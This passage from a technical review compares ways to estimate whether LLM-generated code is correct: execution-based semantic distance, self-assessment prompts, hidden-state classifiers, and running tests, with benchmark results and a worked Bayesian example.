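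A follow-up replaces symbolic execution with simply running the programs. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, sampled ten programs, ran them on ten automatically generated inputs and measured how far their outputs differed from those of the first program:

$$\text{DSDE} = \sum_{i \ne c} p_i\, d_{c,i}$$

Group $c$ contains the first program, $p_i$ is the share of samples in group $i$, and $d_{c,i}$ is roughly the share of inputs on which groups $c$ and $i$ give different results. If two of ten samples differ from the first program on one input in ten, and a third sample differs on every input, the uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.12. A sample that differs only in a rare case therefore adds much less uncertainty than one that gives completely different results.

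This score needs neither token probabilities nor a judge, and on LiveCodeBench its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.84 for four closed models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Bouchard and colleagues also tested two of these models, and functional entropy did slightly better in their study (0.859 against 0.844 for GPT-4o-mini, and 0.857 against 0.808 for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite). The samples and settings differ, but running the code apparently has no large advantage over a good judge. On BigCodeBench, where many different outputs can be correct, the AUROC fell to 0.668 even with more flexible grouping of the programs.

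On HumanEval-X, which has the same problems in several languages, the score performed consistently across Python, Java and C++. This is further evidence that Java itself is not what makes correctness hard to predict.

### Asking the model

An option that needs much less computation is to show the model its own program, ask whether the program is correct and use the probability of the answer "True". This takes one short extra call, but it also requires access to token probabilities.

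In Bouchard and colleagues' experiments, AUROC ranged widely, from 0.529 for Gemini-2.5-Flash on Java to 0.830 for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on Python. For GPT-4o on SQL it was 0.818, higher than for any sampling method. But for GPT-4o-mini on Python, minimum token negentropy scored higher (0.779 against 0.752) without any extra call. A team would have to test the question on its own model and language before relying on it.

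Asking the model to state its confidence in words needs no token probabilities, but it was less accurate on average in all three languages. On Python, its results ranged from 0.597 to 0.795.

### Reading the model's hidden states

A model's hidden states are the lists of numbers it computes at each token before it turns them into probabilities. They contain more information than the probabilities, but only someone running an open model can read them.

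Klassert trained small classifiers to predict from a single hidden state whether a program would pass its tests. Four open models each wrote ten programs for every LiveCodeBench problem. All programs for a given problem went into the same data split, so the test problems were new to the classifiers. The best AUROC per model ranged from 0.86 to 0.91, with Qwen3-Coder the highest. Using the last token of the whole response instead of the last token of the code made little difference.

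In data released by Campos and colleagues, length-normalised sequence probability had a Brier skill score of 0.377 after Platt scaling on Qwen3-Coder's LiveCodeBench responses. The best of their more elaborate calibration methods reached 0.468, and the hidden-state classifier reached 0.589. The dataset includes responses without any code, which may have made the task easier for all three methods.

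Much of the classifiers' success seems to come from recognising hard problems. For Qwen3-Coder, a classifier using the hidden state at the first token of the response, before the model had written any code, reached an AUROC of 0.863. Using the hidden state at the end of the code raised this only to 0.903. Such a classifier may therefore be much less useful for choosing between two attempts at the same problem.

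The classifiers also need thousands of labelled programs, and they perform worse on tasks they weren't trained on. On BigCodeBench's instruction tasks, the best AUROCs were 0.64 to 0.74 even with training on those tasks, and classifiers trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.58 to 0.65. Transfer from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench worked better, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82, but these were still below the results of training on LiveCodeBench itself.

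### When to run tests instead

A team with thorough tests and a safe place to run them doesn't need these scores to decide whether a program works, because the tests check its behaviour directly and take seconds to run. Even without tests, a trial run can catch syntax errors, missing imports and crashes.

*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, by Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), compared having three small models rewrite a program when it failed its tests with having them rewrite it when a classifier on their hidden states indicated high uncertainty. On HumanEval, rewriting after failed tests raised the pass rate by 6 to 26 percentage points, while rewriting because of uncertainty lowered it by 3 to 10 points, apparently because new random attempts replaced correct programs.

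The tests that triggered a rewrite seem to be the same ones that decided the final result, so rewriting was almost certain to improve the results. The changes on HumanEval are all multiples of 3.23 points, which suggests a test set of only 31 problems. Each model's loss would then be one to three programs.

Often, though, a team has no good tests or no safe place to run them. Running the code might delete files or send messages, and it takes too long for an editor that suggests code as the user types.

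A score can still add some information when tests are weak. Suppose a test suite catches 80% of broken programs and never rejects a working one. If a program has a 50% chance of working according to a calibrated score, and it then passes the tests, its chance rises to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20), or 83%. If its chance was 90% before the tests, passing raises it to 98%. This calculation assumes that the suite misses bugs equally often in high-scoring and low-scoring programs. If it mostly misses subtle bugs in high-scoring programs, the 98% figure is too high.
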